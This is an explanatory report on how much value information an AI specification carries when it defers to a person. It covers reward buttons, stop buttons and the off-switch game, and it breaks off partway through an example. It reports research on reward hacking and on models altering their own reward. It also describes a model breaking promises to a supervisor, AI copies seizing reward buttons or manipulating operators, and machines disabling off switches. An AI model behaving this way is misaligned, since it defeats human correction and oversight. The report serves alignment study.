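# How much value content a specification carries when it points to a human

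## Specifications that defer to a person

An AI system's specification is the written statement, formula or training signal that its designers use to try to set what the system should pursue. Some specifications describe the results the designers want. Others describe little and instead refer to a person, or a process that people carry out, whose judgement fills in the rest. This reference is called a pointer. Companies routinely use pointers when they train chatbots, by rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer. Value content is the information that determines which outcomes or actions count as better, and it can be in the specification itself or supplied through it. A specification with a pointer can contain very little value content and still produce behaviour that depends on a great deal of it.

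In a hypothetical clinic, an AI assistant drafts replies to patients' messages and a nurse approves or rejects each draft. A patient writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy when she stands up, and asks whether to stop taking them. The clinic can specify a good reply in two ways.

A clinic can specify good replies to patients' messages with a list of rules. A good reply answers the patient's question in words that someone without medical training can follow. It never changes a dose without the prescriber, and it sends anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. The list grows as soon as anyone tries it on real messages. A patient who feels dizzy should learn that her tablets often cause this, unless she has also fainted, in which case reassurance could do harm. She should also hear that stopping suddenly can be risky, but a patient who already worries about every tablet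 may need to hear this in gentler words, or from a person on the telephone. After a month the clinic has ten pages of rules and still receives messages that they do not cover.

Or it can write one line: send a draft only if the nurse approves it.

The list is a direct specification. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes this method as working out what we value and coding it into the AI, with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a famous example. The line is a specification by pointer. Bostrom calls the more ambitious versions indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a way of finding out what people value and leave the machine to find out. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Referring to a nurse with a queue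 of drafts is a more modest use of the same construction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simpler example. A person writes down a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), seals it in an envelope, locks the envelope in a safe deposit box and tells the AI to maximise whatever is inside. The instruction is complete, but the AI can do nothing useful with it until it learns something about the contents.

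Most specifications combine direct decisions with pointers to people. An entry in the list such as "be polite" is a small pointer, because the machine must find out what patients consider polite. The one-line rule also contains some direct decisions, since it names the nurse rather than the patient, the prescriber or the clinic's lawyer, and it covers only sending. An assistant that never drafted anything would obey it perfectly. To get useful work, the clinic must add an aim, such as writing drafts the nurse will approve. The nurse's verdict then becomes a goal for the assistant as well as a check on what is sent.

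### Kinds of pointer

With a reward button, training steers the machine towards whatever leads a person to press a physical button, and the person presses it when satisfied. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, calls this a terrible plan for powerful systems but works through it anyway. In one example, an operator gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the money becomes $1 billion without law-breaking or "funny business". The operator alone decides what counts as funny business, so the phrase can cover a good part of business ethics without the operator having to spell it out.

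A stop button defers to a person on one yes-or-no question, whether the agent should shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that maximises one utility function unless its programmers press a shutdown button, in which case it maximises a second function that rewards shutting down. Everything else the agent pursues comes from the first function, which the programmers still have to write themselves. The paper treats that function as a possibly flawed first attempt.

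An approval score is a number that an overseer gives to a proposed action, and the machine takes the action it predicts will score highest. At the clinic, the nurse would score each draft from 0 to 10. A preference label records which of two drafts the nurse prefers, and a program fits a scoring rule to thousands of these labels.

Some pointers refer to a judgement that nobody has yet made. Christiano, in *Abstract approval-direction*, considers an agent that picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider *a* a good action. This is idealisation, which means pointing to what a person would judge under improved conditions. The rule fits on one line, but Christiano adds that formally defining V requires formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection".

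### Why the list is hard to write

Much of the appeal of pointers comes from the complexity of value thesis, which holds that no short set of rules or short computer program captures what people care about. The Alignment Forum article *Complexity of value*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2016, summarizes the thesis as the absence of any "simple and non-meta solution" to the question of what an AI should prefer. The term "non-meta" limits the thesis to an AI that has to be complete when its builders finish it and cannot look at humans any further. The thesis therefore leaves room for a short specification that directs the AI to learn the rest from people.

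The article's evidence is mostly a list, compiled by the philosopher William Frankena, of things that many cultures value for their own sake, among them health, truth, beauty, mutual affection, just distribution, freedom, and adventure and novelty. People often try to shorten such a list by treating one entry as a means to another. Freedom tends to make people happier, for example, so perhaps specifying happiness would be enough. But a powerful system that maximised happiness alone would look for the most efficient way to do it, which might be to set a large number of brains to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Specifying "worthwhile happiness" more carefully leads to the same problem. In the article's imagined exchange, the AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human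 in a simulated world. Each time, the programmers have to add a fact about what they want that did not follow from the earlier ones.

Questions of fact seem to be different from questions of value. A few principles, such as preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence, work well across very different subjects, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. According to the thesis, values have no such set of general principles, so a machine that does well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

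*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) shows what happens when a short goal omits something. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that designers train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a system that produces as many recognised emotions as possible. The system would score highest by making vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. The goal has no term for the size or moral worth of the smiling objects, so the system chooses whatever size and moral worth raise the count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares argues that adding a rule against dolls does not help much, because the system still maximises the count and will use the nearest method the rules allow, such as drugs or direct stimulation of the brain.

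A related claim is that value is fragile, so a specification with a small gap loses most of what it was meant to secure. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* compares this to a telephone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison probably overstates the fragility. Patients may get misspelt letters if the clinic's list lacks an entry on spelling, but someone may die if it lacks the entry on chest pain. The harm depends on which entry is missing and how hard the machine exploits the gap. *Superintelligence 14* calls the degree of fragility controversial, and adds that the well-known failures show only what a few people produce in a small part of their time. Nobody has yet tried to write such a list with a thousand researchers over ten years.

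Soares points out that a formal rule for recognising a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible to write, so engineers instead build a system that learns from examples. He proposes the same "level of indirection" for values, rather than trying to list them. But Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, groups learned representations of preferences with hand-written utility functions and constitutional principles, and argues that none of them can by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous.

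The same difficulty arises with more ordinary terms than "happiness". A category is value-laden when nobody could apply it reliably without detailed knowledge of what people want. Suppose someone asks an AI to cure cancer without important side effects. Most people wouldn't mind a cure that raises a thyroid hormone by 5%, but they would call it important if a cure raised serotonin by 5% and noticeably changed the patient's moods. An AI could predict both changes exactly and still not know which side effects count as important, because that depends on what people care about and can't be read from blood chemistry. Whether a model that has read enormous amounts of human text already knows this is a separate question. A broader category can be easier to specify. "Any side effect at all" includes every important side effect and takes much less knowledge to apply, so a designer might ask the AI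 to keep all side effects small and check the remaining ones with a person, in which case the specification again points to a human.

The clinic's list is full of such words, like "needlessly" in "Do not alarm patients needlessly." The assistant could learn from data which sentences alarm people, but which alarms are needless depends on how the clinic weighs frightening a patient for an evening against missing a stroke.

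### Bits, description length and mutual information

Comparing the list with the line requires a unit of information. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. If the assistant had eight stock replies, each equally likely to be right, naming the right one would take 3 bits. The number of bits need not be a whole number. In an example from Telecom Paris, someone reaches you by chance after crossing five junctions where four roads meet. Each junction has three ways onward, so specifying the route takes 5 × log₂ 3 bits, or about 7.9.

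The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. For example, a text of "ab" written 500 times occupies 8,000 bits at eight bits a character. The Python program print("ab"*500) produces it with 15 characters, or 120 bits, so its description length in Python is at most 120 bits. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

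There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs exactly ten bits shorter, so at most one string in 1,024 has a program of that length. *Complexity of value* uses this count to argue that attempts to reduce human values to one simple principle will probably fail. It gives the figure of 1 in 1,024 for a saving of ten bytes, but ten bytes are 80 bits, so the correct proportion is about one in 10²⁴, which strengthens the argument. The argument's weakness is that it applies to strings drawn at random, whereas human values came from evolution and upbringing. English prose has a similar sort of history, and it compresses rather well. The article accepts that there is no general proof against every short proposal.

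The thesis covers only descriptions that developers could actually find and run, because description length doesn't account for running time. A machine with perhaps 100 internal states might in principle pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared, but that description would be useless despite being short.

Two further objections depend on what is supposed to be short. A question attached to *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* infers from the small size of the human genome that the inborn generators of human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector. This may well be right about the inborn part, but it sets no limit on what people learn from decades of experience, and a specification has to capture the adult's values. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that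 human motivation passes through a small number of channels. It estimates that learning values with 10 dimensions would take about 200 times fewer demonstrations than learning values with 1,000. A commenter replies that having few dimensions does not make a description short. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal numbers, but you could not explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the direction works only with the rest of the model, which already contains the concept of an elephant.

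Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable provides, on average, about another. Suppose half of the assistant's drafts are safe to send. A nurse who approves every safe draft and rejects every unsafe one provides 1 bit about safety with each verdict. A tired nurse who misjudges one in ten safe drafts and one in ten unsafe drafts provides 1 − H(0.1) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains at an error rate of *p*. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each verdict provides about 0.53 bits. A nurse who approves everything provides 0 bits, no matter how many drafts there are. Unlike description length, which is a property of a single object such as a list or a program, mutual information describes the relation between two things that vary, such as drafts and verdicts.

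The clinic's one-line rule has 42 characters, or 336 bits at eight bits each. A ten-page list, at 3,000 characters a page, has 240,000 bits, and would still have tens of thousands after good compression. Yet on an ordinary day, following either one might produce much the same reply to the dizzy patient. Similarly, a program can check the spelling of a novel in one line if the dictionary is in another file.

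A reader's comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a complete utility function from human behaviour, presents the disagreement as an imaginary conversation. One speaker says that pointing to human data "cheats the argument from complexity", because a simple instruction takes in a lot of data. The other replies that the instruction is not simple, because somebody has to specify what the "human" is, what to do when that human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions that fit many different goals.

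## How to count value content

Algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description length, makes precise the claim that a short specification can determine a long objective, and shows where the objective's remaining bits are.

K(*x*) is the description length of *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* given *y* as input. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) describes K(*x* | *y*) as the information someone needs, beyond what is in *y*, to restore *x*. A hospital's staff list might take 50,000 bits to describe from scratch, but only a few hundred for someone who has last week's list.

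Let *U* be the objective, a function that gives every possible draft a verdict or a score. Let *h* be data about the person, such as a record of the nurse that is complete enough to settle how she would judge any draft. Let *p* be the program that takes *h* and works out *U*. Then:

K(*U*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*h*) + a small term

K(*U* | *h*) ≤ K(*p*) + a small term

K(*U*) has this limit because we can compute *U* by writing the shortest programs for *h* and *p* one after the other and adding a few lines that run the program for *h* and pass its result to *p*. The shortest program for *U* cannot be longer than this combined program. The small term covers the added lines and a marker that shows where one program stops and the other starts. If *p* is 336 bits long, stating its length takes 9 bits, plus a few more to show where that number ends. If the machine already has *h*, it needs only *p* and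 a line or two, which gives the limit on K(*U* | *h*).

Kolmogorov defined the amount of information in *h* about *U* as K(*U*) − K(*U* | *h*), the number of bits that *h* saves in describing *U*. If a program *p* computes *U* from *h*, then *h* must contain at least K(*U*) − K(*p*) bits about *U*, less the small term. For example, if the objective takes 100,000 bits and the program that computes it from the data about the person takes 336, then that data contains at least 99,600 or so bits about the objective.

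*U* can still be short. A nurse who approves every draft is as complicated as any other person, so K(*h*) is enormous, but the objective that points to her amounts to "send everything," which takes a few bits.

### Ten features of a draft

Suppose the assistant describes each draft and the message it answers by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the draft mentions side effects, whether it is blunt, and whether the patient has fainted. These features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The nurse approves or rejects each one, so a complete table of her verdicts has 1,024 one-bit entries. If the verdicts follow no pattern, no program much shorter than 1,024 bits will reproduce the table.

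Real verdicts follow patterns. Perhaps the nurse in effect gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and approves the draft if the total is above zero. Ten weights at 8 bits each take 80 bits, plus a few fixed lines of program to do the addition. Such rules can produce at most 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, so very few tables fit one.

| Number of features | Arbitrary table of verdicts | One 8-bit weight per feature | "Send a draft only if the nurse approves it" |
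|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 bits | 80 bits | 336 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 bits | 160 bits | 336 bits |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 bits | 240 bits | 336 bits |

The pointer is longer than the weights in every row. Its advantages are that its length stays the same whatever the nurse thinks, and that the clinic doesn't have to know the weights, or even know that weights would work.

A weighted sum might not capture what the nurse wants. Suppose she wants the draft to reassure a patient who has not fainted, and not to reassure one who has. For drafts with no other features, a weighted sum gets this right only if the weights for "has fainted" and "reassures" are each above zero and their total is zero or less, which is impossible. An extra weight for that pair of features solves the problem. Naming one of the 45 possible pairs takes log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.5, and the weight takes 8 more, so each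 such exception adds about 13.5 bits. Even with a weight for every pair, the rule would take only 440 bits.

Researchers disagree about whether human values are more like the table or the weights. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people value most things as a means to something more basic, so one value can be inferred from others. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and bodily integrity. He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. That conclusion goes too far, because the argument does not shorten Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. But the argument does make it likely that a nurse's verdicts on thousands of drafts follow from a much smaller number of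 concerns, together with facts about medicine.

Nobody has measured K(*U*) for a real person. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on LessWrong, guesses that it is between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes. The low figure assumes that a competent AI could look after one species of animal after reading about twenty 1,000-page books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine. The high figure allows a hundred long books on each of a hundred subjects. Most of those pages would contain facts rather than values, so the range is a guess at everything an AI would need to know about people to look after them. A comment on the post points out that the relevant length is relative to a snapshot of the Internet and would be much shorter.

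### Four contributors

The inequalities treat *p* as a single program, but in practice several people and processes supply its parts. It helps to divide the content of a specification that contains a pointer among four contributors: the written formula, the person, the reading rule, and the designers' choices together with the model's earlier training.

The written formula is the clinic's one line, and the person supplies the verdicts.

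The reading rule is the set of assumptions the assistant uses to infer what the nurse values from her verdict. A rejection might mean that the draft was dangerous, that she would have worded it differently, or that she pressed the wrong key at the end of a shift. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule may be long. Even a machine that could predict everything a person would do would need more information to tell which of those actions were mistakes. The argument is mostly qualitative, but if it is right, K(*p*) may be large for any pointer that aims at what the person values rather than at what she does. The boundary between the person and the reading rule is also partly a matter of convention. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* points out that complexity can move between a person's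 goals and her way of pursuing them without raising the total.

Designers' choices are easy to overlook because they often look like engineering. If the clinic's programmers pick their ten features from 100 candidates, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to do it, so the choice takes 44 bits, more than half of what the nurse's weights take. If the programmers leave out bluntness, no nurse can teach the assistant about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a more ambitious system, in which a model of each human being rates that person's recent experience between 0 and 1, and the system averages the ratings. The formula doesn't specify what makes an experience good, but somebody chose an average rather than, say, the lowest score, and somebody has to decide who is competent to give a rating (the text suggests that young children are not).

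The model's earlier training is the hardest of these contributions to estimate, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The model's information about the task is the number of bits by which that program gets shorter when it can use the pretrained model, whose own length isn't counted. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of about 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some tasks. At the clinic, the task would be to agree with the nurse on, say, 90% of drafts, and the reduction in program length would measure how much information the model already had about what nurses approve.

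Processing cannot create algorithmic information, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states, and this theorem helps to tell the contributors apart. However long a machine works on a thousand verdicts, the result contains no more information about the nurse than the verdicts did, apart from a small term for the program. If the assistant has more information than that about her preferences, the extra came from somewhere else, most likely from its training on other people's writing.

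*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) calculates what percentage of the content comes from the person when a person and a model produce a text together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the reply the nurse wants, and a 1 in 4 chance after reading a note from her. Without the note, the reply carries log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. The note makes the reply 250 times as likely, which accounts for log₂ 250 bits, or about 8, so the human contribution is about 80%. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, starts from the same 8 bits but also credits a note for saving the model some thinking. In a small test, he gave a model the correct first step of the solution to each of twelve school mathematics problems. The step clearly helped in six cases, and in the other six its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed.

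Percentages don't work when contributors interact. Suppose the wire from the nurse's approve and reject keys might be correct or reversed, and the nurse might be the ordinary one or someone who disagrees with her about everything. Reversing the wire changes every decision, and so does swapping the nurse, but doing both changes nothing. If each possibility is equally likely, knowing only about the wire or only about the nurse provides 0 bits about which drafts will go out. Knowing both tells you exactly which ones will, so there is no sensible way to say what percentage of the result is due to the nurse.

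The division into four contributors is original to this report, and the clinic's figures are invented to illustrate it.

### Three measures

Description length measures how much designers would have to write if they could not point to anyone. But nobody can compute it in general, and writing short programs gives only upper limits. It also requires a perfect copy. An arbitrary table of 1,024 verdicts needs only about 544 bits if one entry in ten may be wrong, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues define their measure at a chosen level of performance. Description length also leaves out how the content reaches the machine: K(*U* | *h*) is small when the machine has *h*, but a real assistant gets a few hundred key presses instead.

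Mutual information measures how much information about a person's values passes along that route. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as two stages, in which the person's values shape a judgement and the judgement shapes a signal. The signal can carry no more information about the values than the narrower stage lets through. If the tired nurse who misjudges one draft in ten also presses the wrong key one time in ten, 18% of the recorded verdicts are wrong, and each verdict carries about 0.32 bits instead of 0.53.

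The closest published way to count value content also uses mutual information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer with true preferences *r*\* over outcomes and an agent that maximises a substitute, *r̂*. If the designer sends a message of *k* bits and the agent builds *r̂* from that message alone, *k* must be at least the mutual information between *r*\* and *r̂*. They then ask how large *k* must be for a very capable agent to be safe.

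Their lower limit is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The second factor is there because a safe outcome that the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the agent may need others. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer has to describe about a million. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one such outcome would take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of them.

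The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, so the designer's preferences form an arbitrary table, like the 1,024 unpatterned verdicts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes come in clusters of equal value, but the clusters are still independent of one another. If de Font-Reaulx is even roughly right about the structure of values, the true number is much smaller. The result also covers only objectives that the designer fixes before the agent starts to learn about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer would have to specify less if the agent kept asking questions. The clinic's rule works this way, since the nurse judges each draft as it arrives and never has to send the assistant her whole table.

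In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) studies how many bits per step one agent must send another when their memories differ in size. In one example, the agent with the larger memory can distinguish 781 kinds of history and the other only 289. If all kinds are equally common, the smaller agent needs at least about 1.4 bits per step to follow the larger one's intentions. However, the more capable agent sends the messages to the less capable one, which is the reverse of a person instructing a powerful machine, and the experiments use small simulated environments.

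A less obvious weakness of mutual information is that it depends on a population. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) shows that Shannon's measure is roughly an average of Kolmogorov's, and an average has to be taken over something. If every nurse who might be on duty would reject a draft that tells a patient with chest pain to wait a week, then one nurse's rejection provides 0 bits about which values she holds, even though the assistant may depend entirely on nurses for that rule.

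The substitution test replaces the person, keeps the written specification, and compares the behaviour it prescribes before and after the change. This test is also original analysis, though it resembles any experiment that changes one thing at a time. For example, two nurses might differ only in that one tolerates bluntness and the other rejects every blunt draft. For the dizzy patient, the tolerant nurse would approve "This is a common side effect. Do not stop the tablets." The strict nurse would instead approve a draft that begins by saying that many people feel dizzy in the first few weeks and that the clinic can ring the patient. The clinic's line is the same in both cases, so the difference in what the patient reads must come from the nurse.

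The three measures give very different numbers for this disagreement. Of the 1,024 kinds of draft, 512 are blunt. Suppose both nurses reject 400 of these for other faults. The tolerant nurse approves the remaining 112 and the strict nurse rejects them, so in the substitution test the verdict changes for 112 of the 1,024 kinds, or 11%. In description length, the nurses differ by one 8-bit weight. If the nurses are equally likely to be on duty and all kinds of draft are equally common, a single verdict gives an average of 0.11 bits of information about which nurse is on duty.

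Swapping one of these nurses for the other would not reveal anything they agree on, including the rule about chest pain. A more drastic substitute, such as someone who approves everything, would reveal that rule, so the test needs a range of substitutes, and its result depends on which ones are used. The clinic can also test the other contributors. It can keep the nurse and change the reading rule, so that a rejection means "badly worded" instead of "unsafe", or it can change only the model.

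### Objections to counting

Description length depends on the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. As *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states it, switching between any two universal languages changes every description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object described. This constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could use the single character "0" to stand for the correct account of a person's values, making that account one character long.

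This objection partly applies to the clinic's numbers. A translator between two ordinary programming languages takes many thousands of bits, so the difference between 80 and 1,024 is meaningful only because both figures use the same fixed scheme. The pointer's 336 bits depend even more on the language, since they assume a reader who knows English and can find the nurse. A machine that doesn't know what a person is would also have the substantial problem of locating one inside a formal description. Comparisons are safest when the differences are large and the language is one somebody would really use.

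Bits also don't measure moral importance. A single bit records whether the approve and reject keys are connected the right way round, and if it is wrong, the assistant sends everything the nurse wanted to stop. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar error, in which a code cleanup accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed the penalty that keeps a model close to natural language, so instead of gibberish the model produced fluent text that the paper calls "maximally bad output". In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training a reward model (a model that scores answers) on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven others. The labels on those pairs contain at most 1,000 bits, although the texts contain more.

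A prompt can just as easily supply many bits that don't matter. Pass imagines a model that proves a theorem unaided and then attaches a long random string to the proof. A prompt that supplied the string would get credit for nearly all of the string's bits, although it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

Another approach is to weigh information by how much loss it prevents. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if someone used it as well as possible. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 overlooks a heart attack, causing a loss of 10,000 units, and that holding back every draft would cause a greater total loss than sending them all. A perfect warning provides about 0.011 bits per draft and reduces expected loss by 10 units. Suppose also that half of all patients prefer to be addressed by their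 first name, and that a wrong guess causes a loss of 1 unit. Knowing the preference provides 1 bit per draft and reduces expected loss by half a unit. The warning is therefore worth 20 times as much, with about a ninetieth of the information. But someone has to supply the 10,000 and the 1, and those numbers are themselves value content. Expected loss can rank signals once the clinic knows what it cares about, but we still have to count what the clinic had to be told.

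Finally, much of the information about a person has nothing to do with values. A complete record of the nurse includes her shoe size and her memory of the bus timetable. K(*h*) counts all of it, which is one reason the inequality gives only an upper limit. Verdicts also depend on both values and factual knowledge. The nurse may reject a draft because she knows that two drugs interact badly, while a colleague who wants the same thing for the patient approves it because he doesn't know about the interaction.

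The clinic can separate some of this by giving both nurses the same facts and repeating the substitution test. If the disagreement about the drugs disappears, it was about facts. The disagreement about bluntness may be harder to classify. The strict nurse might dislike blunt replies in themselves, or she might believe that patients who get them stop taking their tablets. If her objection rests on that belief, a good study could change her mind, and the weight on bluntness would mostly reflect a fact about patients.

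## Reward buttons and stop buttons

The simplest signal a person can give a machine is a button press. The person either presses or doesn't, so each decision provides at most 1 bit of information. The decision may depend on many considerations, and nearly all of them have to reach the machine in some other way.

### How a machine comes to want the press

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a number, the reward, after some of them. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a future AI that gets its reward when someone presses a button. He assumes the AI works somewhat like a brain, in that it has a model of the world, makes plans with it, and learns from past rewards which situations to aim for. He expects it to want the button pressed, much as people come to want an addictive drug.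 "Want" here means that it picks the plans it expects to end with someone pressing the button.

This only happens under certain conditions. The operator has to give the AI a few real presses, because hearing about them isn't enough. The AI also has to see the press, perhaps on a video feed. The sight of a hand on the button comes just before every reward, so the learning process can easily pick it out as the thing to seek. Any competing reward, such as a bonus for exploring, must be weaker or switched off. The AI should already understand the world fairly well, and it should have seen the operator keep promises, because it will be working for presses that come much later. Byrnes doesn't think the AI would need millions of presses, since a person can plan a return to a restaurant after one delicious meal there.

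The operator can then offer presses in exchange for work. In Byrnes's example, the operator offers the AI a press for earning $1 billion, then withdraws the money and waits a year before pressing. During that year, lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking and "funny business", and the police or the public may notice anything they miss. If the AI is unsure what the operator would object to, it should ask beforehand.

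A bank can confirm the billion dollars, and the ban on law-breaking points to legislatures and courts. Everything else about how the AI may make the money depends on the operator. Suppose the AI has found 20 legal ways to do it. An operator could accept or object to each one, so there are 2²⁰ possible sets of verdicts, or about a million, and the offer is worded the same for all of them. One operator might object to an app that keeps teenagers awake at night, while another objects only to frauds that the law has overlooked. An AI that predicted both operators correctly would build a different company for each.

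Very little of this passes through the button. The press comes after a year and provides at most 1 bit, whereas the verdicts on 20 plans could take 20 bits. The button mainly gives the AI a reason to work out the rest, which it has to do by asking questions or drawing on what it already knows about people.

The arrangement also depends on whether the operator can judge the AI's work. Accountants routinely check company accounts, but Byrnes also considers asking the AI for a plan to make more powerful AI safe, and pressing the button if the plan looks good. Specialists such as Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagree strongly about what a good plan would be, so the AI could produce one that convinces the operator but doesn't work. Byrnes finds it more promising to have one copy of the AI propose a plan and another criticize it. He still expects the scheme to fail eventually, because both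 copies would gain by seizing the buttons or manipulating the people who press them.

### Whether training produces a desire for presses

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a machine can learn from a reward button without wanting anyone to press it. Suppose a person presses the button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at that moment, so the press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Later the robot may learn that the button changes its future behaviour. By then it aims to get trash into cans, and pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" implies that the recipient likes it.

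One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash in the can. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly don't try to maximise it.

Turner's essay covers training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with. Byrnes has a different kind of system in mind and thinks that both of them are right. Turner denies that a desire for presses is inevitable, and Byrnes claims that an operator who follows the right steps can produce one. Byrnes also describes a way to avoid it. The operator pauses the AI after it sends an email, scores the email out of its sight, and restarts it with the reward already delivered. The AI never sees a press, so what it learns to want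 is sending a good email. (He doesn't think this is a safe plan either.)

Even a simple training method might produce a network that pursues reward, according to a reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024). If the rewarded option sometimes changes, the network may learn to estimate how likely a change is and to try something else after five failures. It then adjusts its behaviour to get reward, although the training method contains no such goal.

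In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdraws the part of the original case which held that other goals would form before a system learned what reward was, because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

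More recent evidence suggests that models can become very sensitive to what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, an automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. Late in the run, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

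The experiment is close to a substitution test, since it changes what the model believes about the grader and keeps the task the same. By that test, the late model's honesty depended heavily on the grader. But the model may not have valued reward for its own sake. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward. The grader was also a program, so the result may not carry over exactly to a person with a button. Even so, it is now hard to argue that heavy reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what earns reward.

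The dispute affects how long the person keeps supplying value content. Suppose the nurse rewards the clinic's assistant for good drafts, and then a new study changes her mind about when patients should stop a certain tablet. An assistant that wants her to press the button will change its drafts as soon as it learns of this, but one that has come to prefer the kind of draft she used to reward will keep writing those until further training changes that preference. The pointer to her then worked only during training, and left the second assistant with a copy of her earlier opinions.

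### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its stop button, because it can't pursue the goal after it shuts down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine could have a reason to leave the button alone. It has to be trying to serve the person and unsure what the person wants.

In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the outcome's value to the human, which the human knows but the robot can only assign probabilities to.

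Suppose the clinic's assistant could send replies without approval, and it has drafted one that tells the dizzy patient to keep taking her tablets. It gives a probability of 0.8 that the reply is right, which would be worth +10, and 0.2 that it is harmful, which would be worth −20. If the nurse never makes a mistake, the assistant's options are worth:

Sending the reply at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

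Sending nothing: 0

Deferring to the nurse: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

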